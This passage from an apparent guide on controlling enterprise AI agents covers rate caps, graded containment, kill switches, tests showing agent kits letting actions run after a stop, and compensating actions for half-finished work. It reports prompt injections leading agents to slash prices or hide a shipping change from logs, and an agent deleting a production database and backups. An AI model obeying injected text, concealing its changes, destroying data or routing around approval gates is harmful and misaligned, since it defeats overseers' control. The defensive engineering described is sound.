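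ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers believe this, but its point about speed is sound. If an agent makes 500 role changes in a minute, only an automatic cap can stop it in time. But a person must first decide that 20 an hour is normal, and somebody must judge whether the 21st was an attack or the start of a new school year. Automatic controls take over routine checks but leave people with decisions that require the skills Mitchell and colleagues fear people will lose.

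### Containment and emergency stops

A company that notices a problem with an agent doesn't have to switch it off completely. In Anthony (2026), *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*, Bhakti Pitre of ServiceNow says that a kill switch is "not on and off". An agent that has stopped producing results may only need to be paused and investigated. An agent allowed to discount prices by 10% needs to be stopped immediately if a prompt injection leads it to discount them by 100%. Pitre adds that whoever stops an agent needs to know which business processes depend on it.

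For the triage agent, the responses might run from mild to severe:

1. Lower the daily cap, or return one type of action to approval.
2. Stop giving the agent new tickets, and let it finish the current one.
3. Block all its changes, but let it read so that engineers can study the fault.
4. Revoke its credentials and end every session.

If outsiders may be controlling an agent, the company should immediately remove all of the agent's access, including read access, which may be enough on its own to leak data.

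Zavery demonstrated a stop button for AI agents on stage in May. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how an agent in the demonstration received a hidden instruction to set shipping to $1 and not log the change. After an alert had identified the attack, pressing the button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions and opened a top-priority security incident. At the same event, McDermott described an agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Nobody would have reached the button in time, so software has to trigger some stops itself.

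#### When a stop does not stop everything

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used software kits for building agents and found that a stop often left some actions running. In all six, an action could take effect after the software had reported it cancelled. Five of the kits can pause to ask for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only that action, and others from the same step could go ahead. For example, an agent might request approval to give an employee a payroll role and, in the same step, email her that she has it. If the specialist refuses the request, the email will already have been sent.

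In 1,200 runs with live models, an action went through during the pause 215 times. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the fault stayed hidden. Khan built a separate gate that holds every change until a person decides, rejects late calls from cancelled runs and ignores repeats. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured, but it works only if every change has to pass through it. An agent with another route to the payroll system can bypass it.

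#### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent can leave a task in a bad state, even when the stop works perfectly. Suppose an agent preparing for a new employee has created her email account, reserved a laptop and sent her a start date, but somebody stops it before it adds her to payroll. If nobody notices, she will start work and not be paid.

A common method is the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to database research. Every step has a compensating action, and after a failure the software runs those actions in reverse order. Here it would send the employee a correction, release the laptop and close the account. If it closed the account first, she might never see the correction.

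Administrators should write the compensating actions beforehand. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that asking a language model to find them exposes the recovery to the model's mistakes. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect them with the proposal. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for recovery by grouping related actions and committing them only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This prevents a premature email only if someone has correctly marked email as irreversible.

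After an emergency stop, every unfinished ticket needs a human owner who decides whether to complete or reverse the work. Reversing all of it is often the wrong choice. For example, if the agent has arranged a new employee's account and laptop but hasn't added her to payroll, she still needs both, so a person should add her to payroll.

Revoking the agent's credentials also prevents it from undoing its own changes, so a separate recovery program needs its own account, which the agent cannot use. The owner should check the payroll and email systems directly, since the agent's log may not show a call that took effect after the stop. When the owner restarts the agent, it should first need approval for its actions or do a shadow run, even if it acted alone before.

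A company can test its stop button by stopping the agent in the middle of a batch of test tickets, then checking for changes that arrive later. If someone presses the button at 10:00:00 and the test payroll system records a new role at 10:00:07, the button didn't block one of the routes the agent uses to make changes, and the company needs to find and close it.
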